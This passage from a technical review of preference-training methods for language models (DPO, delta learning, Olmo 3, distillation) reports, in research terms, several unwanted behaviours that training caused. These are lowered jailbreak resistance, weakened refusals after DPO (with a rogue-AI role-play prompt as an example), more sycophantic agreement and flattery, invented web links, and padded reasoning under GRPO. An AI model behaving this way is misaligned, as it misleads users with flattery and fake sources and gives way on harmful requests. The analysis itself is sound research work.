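$$1-\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\right)+\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

This loss depends on more than the margin, unlike DPO's. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of 18, it is 0.669 when the chosen and rejected log-probabilities change by −2 and −20, and 0.618 when they change by +2 and −16, so it favours the case where the chosen answer becomes more likely.

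In trials with instruction-following preference pairs, APO-zero raised IFEval scores by 15 to 20 points over the SFT model. Hugging Face also concludes that preference optimisation teaches models to reason better, and reports improvements in mathematics, science and code. However, the 15-to-20-point gain was in instruction following, and neither claim was tested against a model given further SFT instead. Performance on very long inputs fell, mostly because of the earlier reasoning stage, and the developers recovered it by merging in a small share of an earlier version of the model.

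In Hugging Face's tuning experiments, the best learning rate was about a tenth of the SFT rate, and higher rates damaged long reasoning. Results were stable from 2,000 to 340,000 preference pairs, though long reasoning declined somewhat above 100,000. A $\beta$ of 0.1 worked best, and lower values left the model worse than it was before preference training. In DPO's derivation, a low $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference model, which would explain the damage better than Hugging Face's description of a low $\beta$ as keeping the two close.

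The team skipped reinforcement learning for lack of time and tried it after the release. GRPO nearly doubled the APO model's AIME 2025 accuracy in the direct mode, but it needed a penalty on long answers because the model otherwise learned to write long chains of thought, which that mode is meant to avoid. The length confound therefore isn't limited to preference pairs.

### Pairs that shorten reasoning

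If pairs with a long chosen answer make a model write more, reversing them should make it write less. Jang, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Reason for Text-to-SQL via SFT and DPO*, used this to save computation when turning plain English questions into queries in SQL, the standard database language. Many of these questions are simple lookups, and a chain of thought for them wastes time.

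The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on a mixture of direct and reasoned answers. The fine-tuned model then answered each training question 16 times directly and 16 times with reasoning, and the number of correct answers determined the pair:

| Correct answers | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 in both modes | Direct and correct | Reasoned and correct |
| More when answering directly | Direct and correct | Reasoned and wrong |
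| More when reasoning | Reasoned and correct | Direct and wrong |
| Equal, between 1 and 15 | Correct, in a randomly picked mode | Wrong, in the same mode |

The first row is ThinkPO turned round, since both answers are right and the pair favours the shorter one. Jang and colleagues compared this adaptive model with one that they had trained to reason every time, on two standard collections of questions, Spider and BIRD:

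| | Spider, accuracy (%) | Spider, tokens | BIRD, accuracy (%) | BIRD, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reasons, SFT | 84.6 | 236 | 56.9 | 321 |
| Adaptive, SFT | 85.3 | 187 | 57.2 | 275 |
| Always reasons, SFT then DPO | 69.1 | 234 | 54.0 | 325 |
| Adaptive, SFT then DPO | 86.2 | 176 | 58.2 | 265 |

The finished adaptive model used about 25% fewer tokens on Spider and 18% fewer on BIRD than the model trained by SFT and DPO to reason every time, and it reasoned more often on harder questions. Most of the saving came from SFT. DPO shortened the adaptive model's answers by another 6% on Spider and 4% on BIRD, and added about a point of accuracy on each.

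For the model that always reasons, DPO lowered accuracy on Spider by 15 points. A majority vote over eight sampled answers still scored 83.3%, so the model could often find the right query but had become unreliable on a single attempt. Jang and colleagues don't explain the drop. They used the same peak learning rate for DPO as for SFT, about ten times the rate suggested by Hugging Face's experiments, and they added no likelihood term. Either choice could be responsible.

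## 2025: learning from the difference between two weak answers

Most of the methods described so far depend on a good chosen answer, usually a verified solution or a reply that a strong judge rated highly. Lahlou and colleagues (2024) used weaker models, but only to write the rejected steps. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) asked whether the chosen answer needs to be good. They proposed that a model can learn from the gap in quality between two answers even if it could already write something better than either. Later that year, Olmo 3's developers built their preference stage on this idea, known as delta learning.

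### The hypothesis and its first tests

Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, on whatever scale the developer cares about. The hypothesis is that there are natural preference pairs, with $\mu(x,y_w) > \mu(x,y_l)$, that meet two conditions:

1. **Low absolute quality.** The chosen answer is no better than what the model can already produce, so SFT on it hurts the model or at best doesn't help.
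2. **Extrapolated gain.** Preference training on the pair takes the model beyond the quality of the chosen answer.

This claims only that such pairs exist, which leaves open how common they are and how to recognise them.

In their first test, Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model that ranked near or above Llama 3.2 3B on Chatbot Arena. The strongest model left was Vicuna-33B, from 2023. They then trained two finished Llama 3 chat models on the remaining data, using either DPO on the pairs or SFT on the chosen answers alone.

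| Average of eight tests | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

SFT lowered scores much more than DPO raised them. On the 8-billion-parameter model, over half of the drop from SFT came from AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval, but SFT also lowered the MATH score from 43.0 to 34.6, whereas DPO raised it to 43.9. The answers in this experiment were weak, but GPT-4 chose the better ones, so the labels still came from a strong model.

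The second test used a quality that a program can count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 of them on average when a prompt asked for bold sections. The researchers trained it on answers with a fixed number of headings:

| Training | Headings in chosen answer | Headings in rejected answer | Headings the model then wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
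| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on answers with three headings lowered the heading count. DPO on pairs that favoured three headings over two raised it to 81.1, although no answer in those pairs had more than three. Reversing the preference lowered the count, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged, so the effect came from the difference between the answers.

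This result supports the hypothesis. Writing 81 headings is a great success by the researchers' measure of quality, but the model also put nearly every word of some passages in bold, which made the text almost unreadable. The model learned from the pairs to write more headings, but not when to stop. If the better answers in a dataset also tend to be longer or more flattering, DPO could exaggerate those traits in the same way.

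The third test removed the strong judge. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the chosen answers to 50,000 prompts, and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B wrote the rejected ones. The chosen answers were therefore no better than what the 8B model already produced. DPO raised its average from 63.9 to 64.3, with small gains on seven of the eight tests. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the pairs reversed lowered it to 63.2. A gain of 0.4 is too small to be convincing alone, but the drop with reversed pairs makes chance a less likely explanation.

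### Matching Tülu 3 with small models

Geng and colleagues then tried the idea at full scale. They kept Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model and its preference prompts but replaced the answers, which had come from a pool of strong models, and the labels, which had come from GPT-4o. One small model wrote every chosen answer, and the next smaller model in the same family wrote every rejected one. Nobody checked which answer was better, which saved about $10,000 of GPT-4o labelling. With a 3-billion-parameter model writing the chosen answers, generating the data took about 6% of the original computation.

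| Preference data for DPO | Average of 11 tests: chosen model → trained model | GSM8K: chosen model → trained model | MATH: chosen model → trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 57.2 | 76.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 → 59.3 | 66.2 → 79.8 | 41.6 → 39.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 → 61.1 | 75.7 → 81.5 | 39.6 → 40.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 → 63.4 | 77.7 → 83.4 | 63.1 → 42.6 |
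| Tülu 3's own pairs | 63.0 | 84.2 | 42.6 |

The best dataset of weak answer pairs performed about as well as Tülu 3's. It scored 0.4 points higher, but that difference means little because the researchers kept the best of five random seeds, as Tülu 3's developers had also done. When the researchers repeated the comparison on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the pairs of weak answers reached an average of 55.0 and the original pairs 54.8.

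The MATH scores are poor evidence for learning from weak answers, because all three models that supplied the preferred answers were already better at MATH than the model being trained. Qwen 2.5 3B scored twice as high. GSM8K is a fairer test. Qwen 2.5 1.5B solved 66.2% of the GSM8K problems, almost ten percentage points fewer than the SFT model, yet training the SFT model to prefer its answers to those of a still weaker model raised the SFT model's score to 79.8%.

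The researchers found several kinds of difference between the paired answers. In one problem, Dani brings two and a half dozen cupcakes to a class of 27 students, a teacher and an aide, and three students are away. The 3-billion-parameter model counted 26 people and correctly answered that 4 cupcakes were left over. The 1.5-billion-parameter model omitted the two adults and answered 6. On another prompt, both models gave the right answer, but only the larger one explained it. Pairs like the second teach a model to show its reasoning, which may account for part of the improvement in mathematics.

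Model size is an unreliable guide to answer quality for any one prompt, but it was reliable enough on average to use for training. GPT-4o rated the larger model's answer as better in 80.5% of pairs. Training on the same answers with GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from using size alone.

### How large the gap must be

To separate the size of the gap from the quality of the chosen answer, Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets, one from every pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated 10,000 answers from each model on a scale of 1 to 5. Performance after DPO rose with the average gap in rating up to a gap of about 0.55, then levelled off. Tülu 3's pairs and the best pairs from weak models both had gaps above that threshold. This would explain why HelpSteer, which has many near-ties, had so little effect as a preference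 dataset.

Improving the chosen answers added little to DPO's gains once they were about as good as the SFT model's own. Chosen answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was much weaker than the SFT model, brought smaller gains than expected from the gap between them and the rejected answers. SFT helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than the one in training, and its gains kept growing as the answers improved. But DPO with chosen answers from the 3-billion-parameter model gained more than SFT on answers from the 72-billion-parameter one. This comparison slightly disadvantages SFT, because Tülu 3's model had already been through SFT on answers from people and GPT-4o.

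Two datasets made the model worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. The probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers both fell during training, an effect called likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the model's own, because DPO then makes good behaviour less likely.

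Ranking answers by model size can also teach the wrong behaviour where the larger model is worse than the smaller one. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak, or talk into answering harmful requests, than Qwen 2.5 1.5B. After the Tülu model was trained to prefer the 3B model's answers to the 1.5B model's, its average resistance to jailbreaks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Tülu 3's own preference pairs, which use the same prompts, also lowered it, to 79.1, so the prompts may be partly responsible.

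### Why two poor teachers can help

Geng and colleagues proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each input one of two labels. The inputs $x$ are random vectors from a symmetric bell-shaped distribution. The true label is 1 when $\langle\theta^*,x\rangle \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise, where the vector $\theta^*$ represents the true rule. A classifier with parameters $\theta$ is wrong when its boundary and the true one put $x$ on different sides, so its error rate is the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$ divided by 180°.

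A student with parameters $\theta_0$ learns from two teachers, a better one with parameters $\theta_w$ and a worse one with parameters $\theta_l$. For each input, the better teacher's label is the chosen answer and the worse teacher's label is the rejected one. The loss is a simplified preference loss with no reference model:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\log p_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big], \qquad p_\theta(1\mid x)=\sigma(\langle\theta,x\rangle)$$

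The gradient of $\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is $(y-\sigma(\langle\theta,x\rangle))\,x$. Subtracting the two gradients cancels the $\sigma$ terms, so each training step moves the student along $(y_w-y_l)\,x$. Inputs on which the teachers agree have no effect. Averaged over all the inputs, the student moves in the direction

$$v = \frac{\theta_w}{\lVert\theta_w\rVert}-\frac{\theta_l}{\lVert\theta_l\rVert}$$

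A case with two dimensions shows how this can work when both teachers are worse than the student:

| | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True rule | (1, 0) | 100% |
| Student | (0.8, 0.6) | 80% |
| Better teacher | (0.6, 0.8) | 70% |
| Worse teacher | (0, 1) | 50% |
| Student after adding the teachers' difference | (1.4, 0.4) | 91% |

Both teachers lie on the same side of the true rule as the student but further from it, so imitating either would turn the student away from the true rule. Subtracting the worse teacher from the better gives (0.6, −0.2), which points mostly towards the true rule because the error the teachers share largely cancels.

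The result depends on the teachers' errors as well as their accuracy. If the worse teacher is (0, −1) instead, it's still right half the time, but the difference becomes (0.6, 1.8). Adding that takes the student to (1.4, 2.4) and lowers its accuracy to 67%. Geng and colleagues' condition for success separates these cases. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_w$ and $\alpha_l$ be the cosines of the angles that the student and the two teachers make with the true rule, and let $u_0$ and $u_v$ be the parts of the student (scaled to length 1) and of $v$ that are perpendicular to it. Training can improve the student if

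$$(\alpha_w-\alpha_l)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle u_0,u_v\rangle$$

The left side is the useful signal from the gap, and the right side measures how much the teachers' difference reinforces the student's existing error. The left side is 0.6 × 0.36 = 0.216 in both examples, while the right side is −0.096 in the first and 0.864 in the second.

With many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the right side is usually close to zero. For a student that is 80% accurate and random teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, more than 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of teacher pairs to help. Training also has to stop before the student learns too many of the teachers' errors.

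The theorem makes it plausible that two poor sources can teach something useful, and its condition gives a reason why some positive gaps fail. But it doesn't establish that weak answers will improve a language model. It assumes that the teachers' errors are random apart from their overall accuracy, whereas language models used as teachers learn from much the same text as the model they are training and may share many of its mistakes. It also predicts that a larger gap brings a larger gain, but in the experiments with Qwen models the gains levelled off.

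### The preference stage of Olmo 3

In December 2025, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, applied delta learning to models that reason at length. They had already trained their 7-billion-parameter model by SFT on about 2.3 million examples, many with long chains of thought from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Further imitation of a strong open reasoning model, Qwen3 32B, made it worse. They therefore used the same model's answers in preference pairs:

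1. They collected 200,000 prompts covering chat, precise instructions, mathematics, code, science and safety. About a tenth were mathematics problems.
2. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer to each prompt, and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one, both with a chain of thought. The size of the model served as the label.
3. They filtered the chosen answers for faults such as repetition and mentions of other developers' models. They left the rejected answers alone, since a mistake there may be useful. They also removed prompts that overlapped with their tests.
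4. They ran DPO for one pass, trying several learning rates and dataset sizes, because stopping early turned out to matter.

Tülu 3's method of sampling answers from a varied pool of models was less practical here, because few models had openly readable chains of thought. Testing prompt mixtures with long answers also took a lot of compute, so the team picked three promising mixtures from experiments with short answers and tried only those.

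A comparison on a development version of the model included continued SFT on the chosen answers, the control that many earlier studies had left out:

| | Average of ten tests | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, source of chosen answers | 83.2 | 80.3 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, source of rejected answers | 35.1 | 11.2 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
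| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 70.3 | 71.0 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| Continued SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 | 61.0 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 75.7 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Continued SFT lowered the score on all ten tests, while DPO with the same chosen answers raised the average by 2.6 points. This is evidence that a reasoning model can learn something from rejected answers that it doesn't learn from imitating the chosen ones.

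However, Qwen3 32B beat the Olmo model on all ten tests, so this isn't a case of learning from two weak answers. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that Qwen's answers were still worse than the SFT data the Olmo model had already seen. That may be true of some answers, but the test scores are not evidence for it. Continued SFT might also have done harm by changing the model's style or its mixture of tasks. The experiment shows that imitation no longer helped, which is the hypothesis's practical test, but it doesn't show that the chosen answers were poor.

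The team also tested whether the preference stage was worth keeping before RLVR. They ran 1,000 steps of RLVR on the released SFT model and on the DPO model:

| | Average of ten tests | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 69.6 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 57.9 | 77.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 74.6 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 60.6 | 75.9 |
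| SFT, then RLVR | 71.9 | 70.0 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 63.1 | 82.8 |
| SFT, then DPO, then RLVR | 74.1 | 73.2 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 62.9 | 82.3 |

The full sequence had the highest average score, and DPO alone did slightly better than RLVR alone. The paper's claim that starting RLVR from the DPO model "consistently yields better performance" is too strong, because RLVR straight after SFT was ahead by 0.2 points on ZebraLogic and 0.5 on IFEval. The scores come from a single run, so both these small differences and the full sequence's 2.2-point lead on average are uncertain. About a third of that lead comes from one test, GPQA, where the full sequence led by 7.5 points. RLVR also lowered the DPO model's scores on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench.

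DPO made the model worse at following exact instructions. Its IFEval score fell by 2.0 points in the released model and by 4.5 in the development version. The two Qwen models are closer on IFEval than on any of the other nine tests, so the pairs may have contained relatively little useful contrast for it. RLVR, which rewarded the model for meeting constraints that a program can check, more than made up the loss. The score on MATH, which the order test left out, also fell after DPO, from 94.4 to 92.4, then rose to 95.1 in the final model.

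Ettinger and colleagues report that DPO improved Olmo 3's pass@k on the AIME problems as well as its accuracy on a single attempt. They conclude that DPO widened the range of problems the model could solve, in addition to making it more consistent. By contrast, a round of DPO in Tu and colleagues' experiment left pass@8 on MATH500 unchanged. This may be because Tu's model learned from its own attempts, while Olmo 3 learned from a stronger model that could supply approaches Olmo 3 rarely found itself. The evidence for a wider range is still limited, since the two AIME tests contain only 60 problems in total.

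### What else separates two models' answers

When the same model writes every chosen answer, its habits become clues to the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how strong such a clue can be. Suppose the chosen model shows some irrelevant trait, such as headings, in a share $p_w$ of its answers, and the rejected model shows it in a share $p_l$. A classifier that looks only at this trait, and guesses when both answers are alike, identifies the chosen answer with accuracy

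$$\frac12+\frac12\,\lvert p_w-p_l\rvert$$

If the larger model uses headings in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, guessing the chosen answer from headings alone would be right 75% of the time. Adding more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this. If a judge instead chooses between answers from a varied pool of models, the same model's answers are sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so its habits predict less well which answer was chosen. But if better models use more headings, headings will still help predict the choice.

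Their results conflicted with delta learning. They took the preference prompts for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and built new datasets, each with answers from a single pair of models and the larger model's answer always chosen. The original data, which came from many models, raised the OLMo model's average score on four tests by 4.8 points, while the single-pair datasets lowered it by an average of 0.14 points. Of six other models trained with Qwen3 4B's answers chosen over Qwen3 0.6B's, three got worse, and the rest stayed level or gained much less than they did from the original data. DPO separated the chosen and rejected answers more easily when they came from a single pair, which suggests that it was learning the models' habits instead of the quality of their answers. Using answers from more models, still without a judge, partly fixed the problem for most of the models tested.

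This conflicts with Geng and colleagues' results on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, where a single pair matched the original data. The two groups used different models to write the answers and trained models of different sizes, and neither comparison shows which difference matters. Curci and colleagues chose their training settings using separate tests from the ones they report, so their scores are less likely to be inflated by picking the settings that scored best.

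Olmo 3's developers partly avoided the risk in their Instruct version, which answers without a long chain of thought. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the Instruct version's preference data combined 125,000 pairs from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, labelled by model size, with 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model and 10,000 conversations of several turns. Even so, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with a user's mistaken view) more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after RLVR. Training only on the size-labelled pairs raised the rate more than training only on the judged pairs.

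The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes mixed results from using the long-reasoning pairs on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. At first, DPO left the model less accurate than SFT had. The cause appeared to be load balancing, a mechanism that spreads tokens evenly among the experts. With it on, the leading expert changed for 54% of tokens during DPO, compared with 5% when the developers switched it off. With load balancing off, DPO improved helpfulness and preserved reasoning, a more modest result than Olmo 3's gains.

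### Tracing unwanted behaviour to Ai2's preference data

The Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, publishes all of Olmo 3's preference pairs, in a collection called Dolci. This lets outsiders check what the pairs teach. In June 2026, researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, did so with the roughly 260,000 pairs used for the Instruct version. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe a way to predict the effects of DPO before running it:

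1. They passed both answers in every pair through an SFT model, in most experiments a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained on Olmo 3's SFT data.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features, recorded which concepts were active in each answer.
3. They grouped features that tend to occur together, and grouped pairs whose answers contain similar concepts.
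4. Within each group of pairs, they measured how much more often a concept appeared in chosen answers than in rejected ones, compared with the rest of the dataset.

For example, if refusals appear in 10% of the chosen answers and 40% of the rejected answers about one topic, but are equally common in both on other topics, DPO should make the model refuse less on that topic. Bhalla and colleagues compared such predictions with how the model's answers actually changed after training. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.9$). A second method, which looked for changes tied to a particular kind of prompt, accounted for 58%. The test prompts came from Dolci, so the figures may be lower on unfamiliar requests.

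One predicted change was a loss of safeguards. An example prompt in Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* asks the model to play a rogue AI in a fictional world without ethics and find a drug dealer. The chosen answer plays along and the rejected answer refuses. After DPO, the model was more willing to describe an illegal gun modification for a supposed thriller. The researchers found weaker safeguards after DPO in Llama and Olmo models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the largest of which was trained on Tülu 3's preference pairs. The SFT models had also refused more harmless requests than the DPO models, so some of the change was a general decline in refusals.

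Other effects were harder to foresee. DPO made the model add more web links to answers on sensitive topics, and nearly all of the links were invented. The model also began to praise users who asked nonsensical physics questions, though its general sycophancy scores changed little. This seems to conflict with the doubling found in Olmo 3, but the two studies used different models and tests. One group of pairs favoured fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. In its September 2026 account of the work, Ai2 singled out this example as a shift nobody would have thought to test for.

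An earlier Goodfire study of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 traced harmful compliance to individual preference pairs. Removing those pairs and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63%. Keeping them but swapping the chosen and rejected labels reduced it by 78%, which suggests that many of the labels were wrong.

For the Dolci safeguards, the most reliable remedy was reward shaping, which gives the unwanted concept its own score $s(x,y)$ and subtracts it from the reward with a weight $\lambda$:

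$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,s(x,y)$$

In DPO's terms, the loss then attributes part of each label to the concept, so the model learns less from that label. If the concept already accounts for a scaled margin of 2, the pair's initial weight falls from 0.50 to 0.12. Across the models, this restored refusals of harmful requests while keeping much of DPO's gain in general ability.

The narrower behaviours were harder to correct. Bhalla and colleagues only partly reduced the invented links, and their reductions in physics flattery and the odd fan fiction could be due to chance. Even after they removed the preference pairs that matched the fan fiction, DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write it. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in Olmo 3's SFT data, so the model had probably learned the behaviour before preference training.

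## 2026: preference training beside reinforcement learning and distillation

Olmo 3's developers got their best average score by placing DPO between SFT and RLVR. In 2026 several large developers switched to training a group of specialist models and then combining them into one. Smaller projects kept using preference pairs, often for a narrow purpose such as repairing damage from SFT.

### From one model to many teachers

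In the November talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Nathan Lambert (2026) divides the history of these recipes into four periods. Lambert was also first author on *Tülu 3*.

| Period | Examples | Recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | InstructGPT | SFT, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning |
| 2024 | Llama 3, Tülu 3 | More stages, including RLVR |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Large-scale reinforcement learning at the centre |
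| 2026 | MiMo-V2-Flash | Many specialist models, merged back into one |

Computing has also shifted towards post-training. Lambert reproduces estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis for Anthropic and OpenAI combined, in which post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% of computing at the start of 2024 to 55% at the end of 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026), Lambert writes that in just 18 months post-training went from a fairly light process to the main driver of progress in the strongest models.

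The method in the table's last row is multi-teacher on-policy distillation. According to Lambert, MiMo-V2-Flash, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, introduced it, and DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models also use it. It has three stages:

1. The developer trains one shared model by SFT, which gives it a foundation in reasoning.
2. Copies of this model become specialists in separate domains, such as mathematics or programming, through more SFT and then reinforcement learning.
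3. A student model writes its own answers to prompts from all the domains. The specialists act as teachers and score each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards theirs. The student becomes the final model.

On-policy distillation commonly scores a token by comparing the probabilities that the student $\pi_\theta$ and the teacher $\pi_T$ give it:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

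Training lowers the average of this score over the student's answers. When the score is summed over a whole answer, its average is the KL divergence term in the RLHF objective, with the teacher in place of the reference model. Suppose the student is answering the question about Natalia's clips and correctly writes 48/2 = 24, but then wrongly writes 48−24. The student gave "24" a probability of 90% and the teacher gives it 95%, so the score is −0.05 and training barely changes that probability. The student gave the minus sign 60%, but the teacher gives it only 2%, so the score is 3.40 and training sharply lowers the minus sign's probability. GRPO would give every token of this failed attempt the same negative advantage. Step-level preference methods can also isolate the mistake, but they need GPT-4 or many sampled continuations to find it.

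Lin and Han (2026) point out in *Surgical Post-Training* that on-policy distillation requires access to the teacher's token probabilities and a tokenizer shared by teacher and student. Specialist models trained from copies of the same model meet both conditions. When a proprietary teacher returns only text, developers have to train the student to imitate its answers or use them to build preference pairs.

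It's unclear how much pairwise training remains in the largest recipes. Lambert still counts preference tuning as one of the three main methods of post-training, with SFT and RLVR. The talk's diagram shows only SFT and reinforcement learning for the specialist teachers, but according to the text, these teachers go through older-style recipes, which could include a preference stage. Lambert's outline therefore doesn't prove that the large developers have dropped preference pairs.

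### Whether ranking suits problems with right answers

In March 2026, Lin and Han argued that developers should stop ranking answers to reasoning problems. They said that knowing one answer is better than another may be enough for creative writing, but that training on mathematics should make the correct solution more likely and the incorrect one less likely. DPO only requires the gap between them to grow. In their DPO run, the rejected answers' rewards eventually fell steeply while the chosen answers' rewards stopped rising.

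They built their pairs by correcting the model's own mistakes:

1. Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning switched off, attempted mathematics problems, and the researchers kept the solutions with wrong final answers.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected each solution, changing as little as possible and keeping the original style. The researchers discarded corrections that still had the wrong final answer.
3. They measured how much of each correction was new and dropped those above 60%. If 17 of a correction's 20 tokens appear in the same order in the original, the new share is 15%.

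This gave about 4,000 pairs, for which Gemini cost $278. The corrected solution is the chosen answer and the original is the rejected one. In place of DPO's loss, they used binary cross-entropy, which classifies each answer separately as right or wrong:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Yuan, Cui and colleagues had added the same two terms to the loss of their reward model in 2024. Here they train the language model itself. With $\beta = 0.1$, two outcomes with the same margin now have different losses:

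| Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability | DPO loss | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −20 | 0.153 | 0.925 |
| +2 | −16 | 0.153 | 0.782 |

A second version, called binary classifier optimisation (BCO), subtracts a shift $\delta$ from both rewards. The shift is halfway between the average chosen reward and the average rejected reward. It stops the updates from shrinking when rewards rise overall, but it also brings back part of what Lin and Han object to. If every pair changed as in the first row, $\delta$ would be −1.1, and if every pair changed as in the second row, it would be −0.7. The loss would be 0.682 in both cases. BCO would then push the two answers in a pair with equal force, as DPO does, but with a weight that shrinks more slowly. The version without the shift is therefore the better test of their argument.

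| Qwen3-8B, accuracy (%) | Six mathematics tests | Connect Four | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.8 | 10.9 | 83.0 |
| SFT on Gemini's own solutions | 41.0 | 12.0 | 79.6 |
| SFT on the corrected solutions | 50.5 | 14.1 | 80.0 |
| DPO | 46.9 | 31.8 | 84.7 |
| Binary cross-entropy | 51.5 | 31.1 | 85.8 |
| BCO | 52.1 | 36.0 | 84.8 |

DPO did not improve mathematics here, while SFT on the chosen answers alone raised the average by 3.7 points. In Olmo 3, by contrast, continued SFT made the model worse and DPO improved it. However, SFT lowered the IFEval score here, while both binary losses improved mathematics without lowering it.

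Some of these differences are uncertain. Lin and Han say they averaged 16 attempts on each AIME problem, but 16 attempts per problem can't produce their score of 22.0% on 30 problems, while five can. They also trained the SFT models at five times the learning rate of their own method, which may account for part of the forgetting. Connect Four, where the model has to find winning moves, accounts for nearly half of BCO's average gain across the nine tests.

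The Connect Four results also weaken the case against ranking, because the questions have right answers and DPO nearly tripled the model's score on them. But the gain may not come from the rejected answers. Lin and Han tried a loss that keeps only the first term of binary cross-entropy, so the model never trains on a wrong solution. The model scored 35.2% on Connect Four and 83.7% on IFEval, but only 45.3% in mathematics. They conclude that the reference model in the reward prevents forgetting. As in DPO, the updates shrink as the probability of the chosen answer rises relative to its probability under the reference model, which doesn't happen in SFT. They attribute the poor mathematics score to text shared by the corrected and faulty solutions, since raising the probability of the corrected solution also raises that of the faulty one.

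The choice of pairs mattered about as much as the loss. With 2,000 pairs, BCO reached 49.0% in mathematics when the chosen answers were Gemini's corrections of the model's solutions, but 44.1% when Gemini had written them from scratch. Lin and Han's method had a much smaller lead over DPO plus an SFT loss than over plain DPO. They report that it beat DPO plus an SFT loss on all five tests, but by 0.4 to 1.4 points on the three mathematics tests. For that comparison, they list the scores from their 2,000-pair run.

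DPO raised the released Olmo 3 model's scores on AIME and LiveCodeBench, where a program can check the answers. This contradicts the general claim that ranking is unsuitable for reasoning. Olmo 3's pairs came from two models of very different ability, so the answers differed throughout, whereas the answers in Lin and Han's pairs are nearly identical, which can encourage likelihood displacement. The safer conclusion is that plain DPO works badly on nearly identical answers unless the developer moves the shared steps into the prompt, as Step-DPO does, or adds a term that supports the chosen answer.

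Training with BCO first also improved reinforcement learning, raising GRPO's average on five tests from 46.3% to 55.1%, though Connect Four again accounted for about half of the gain. BCO took about 8 processor-hours and GRPO about 104. Lin and Han don't report results for GRPO after DPO, so the binary loss may not have been necessary for this gain.

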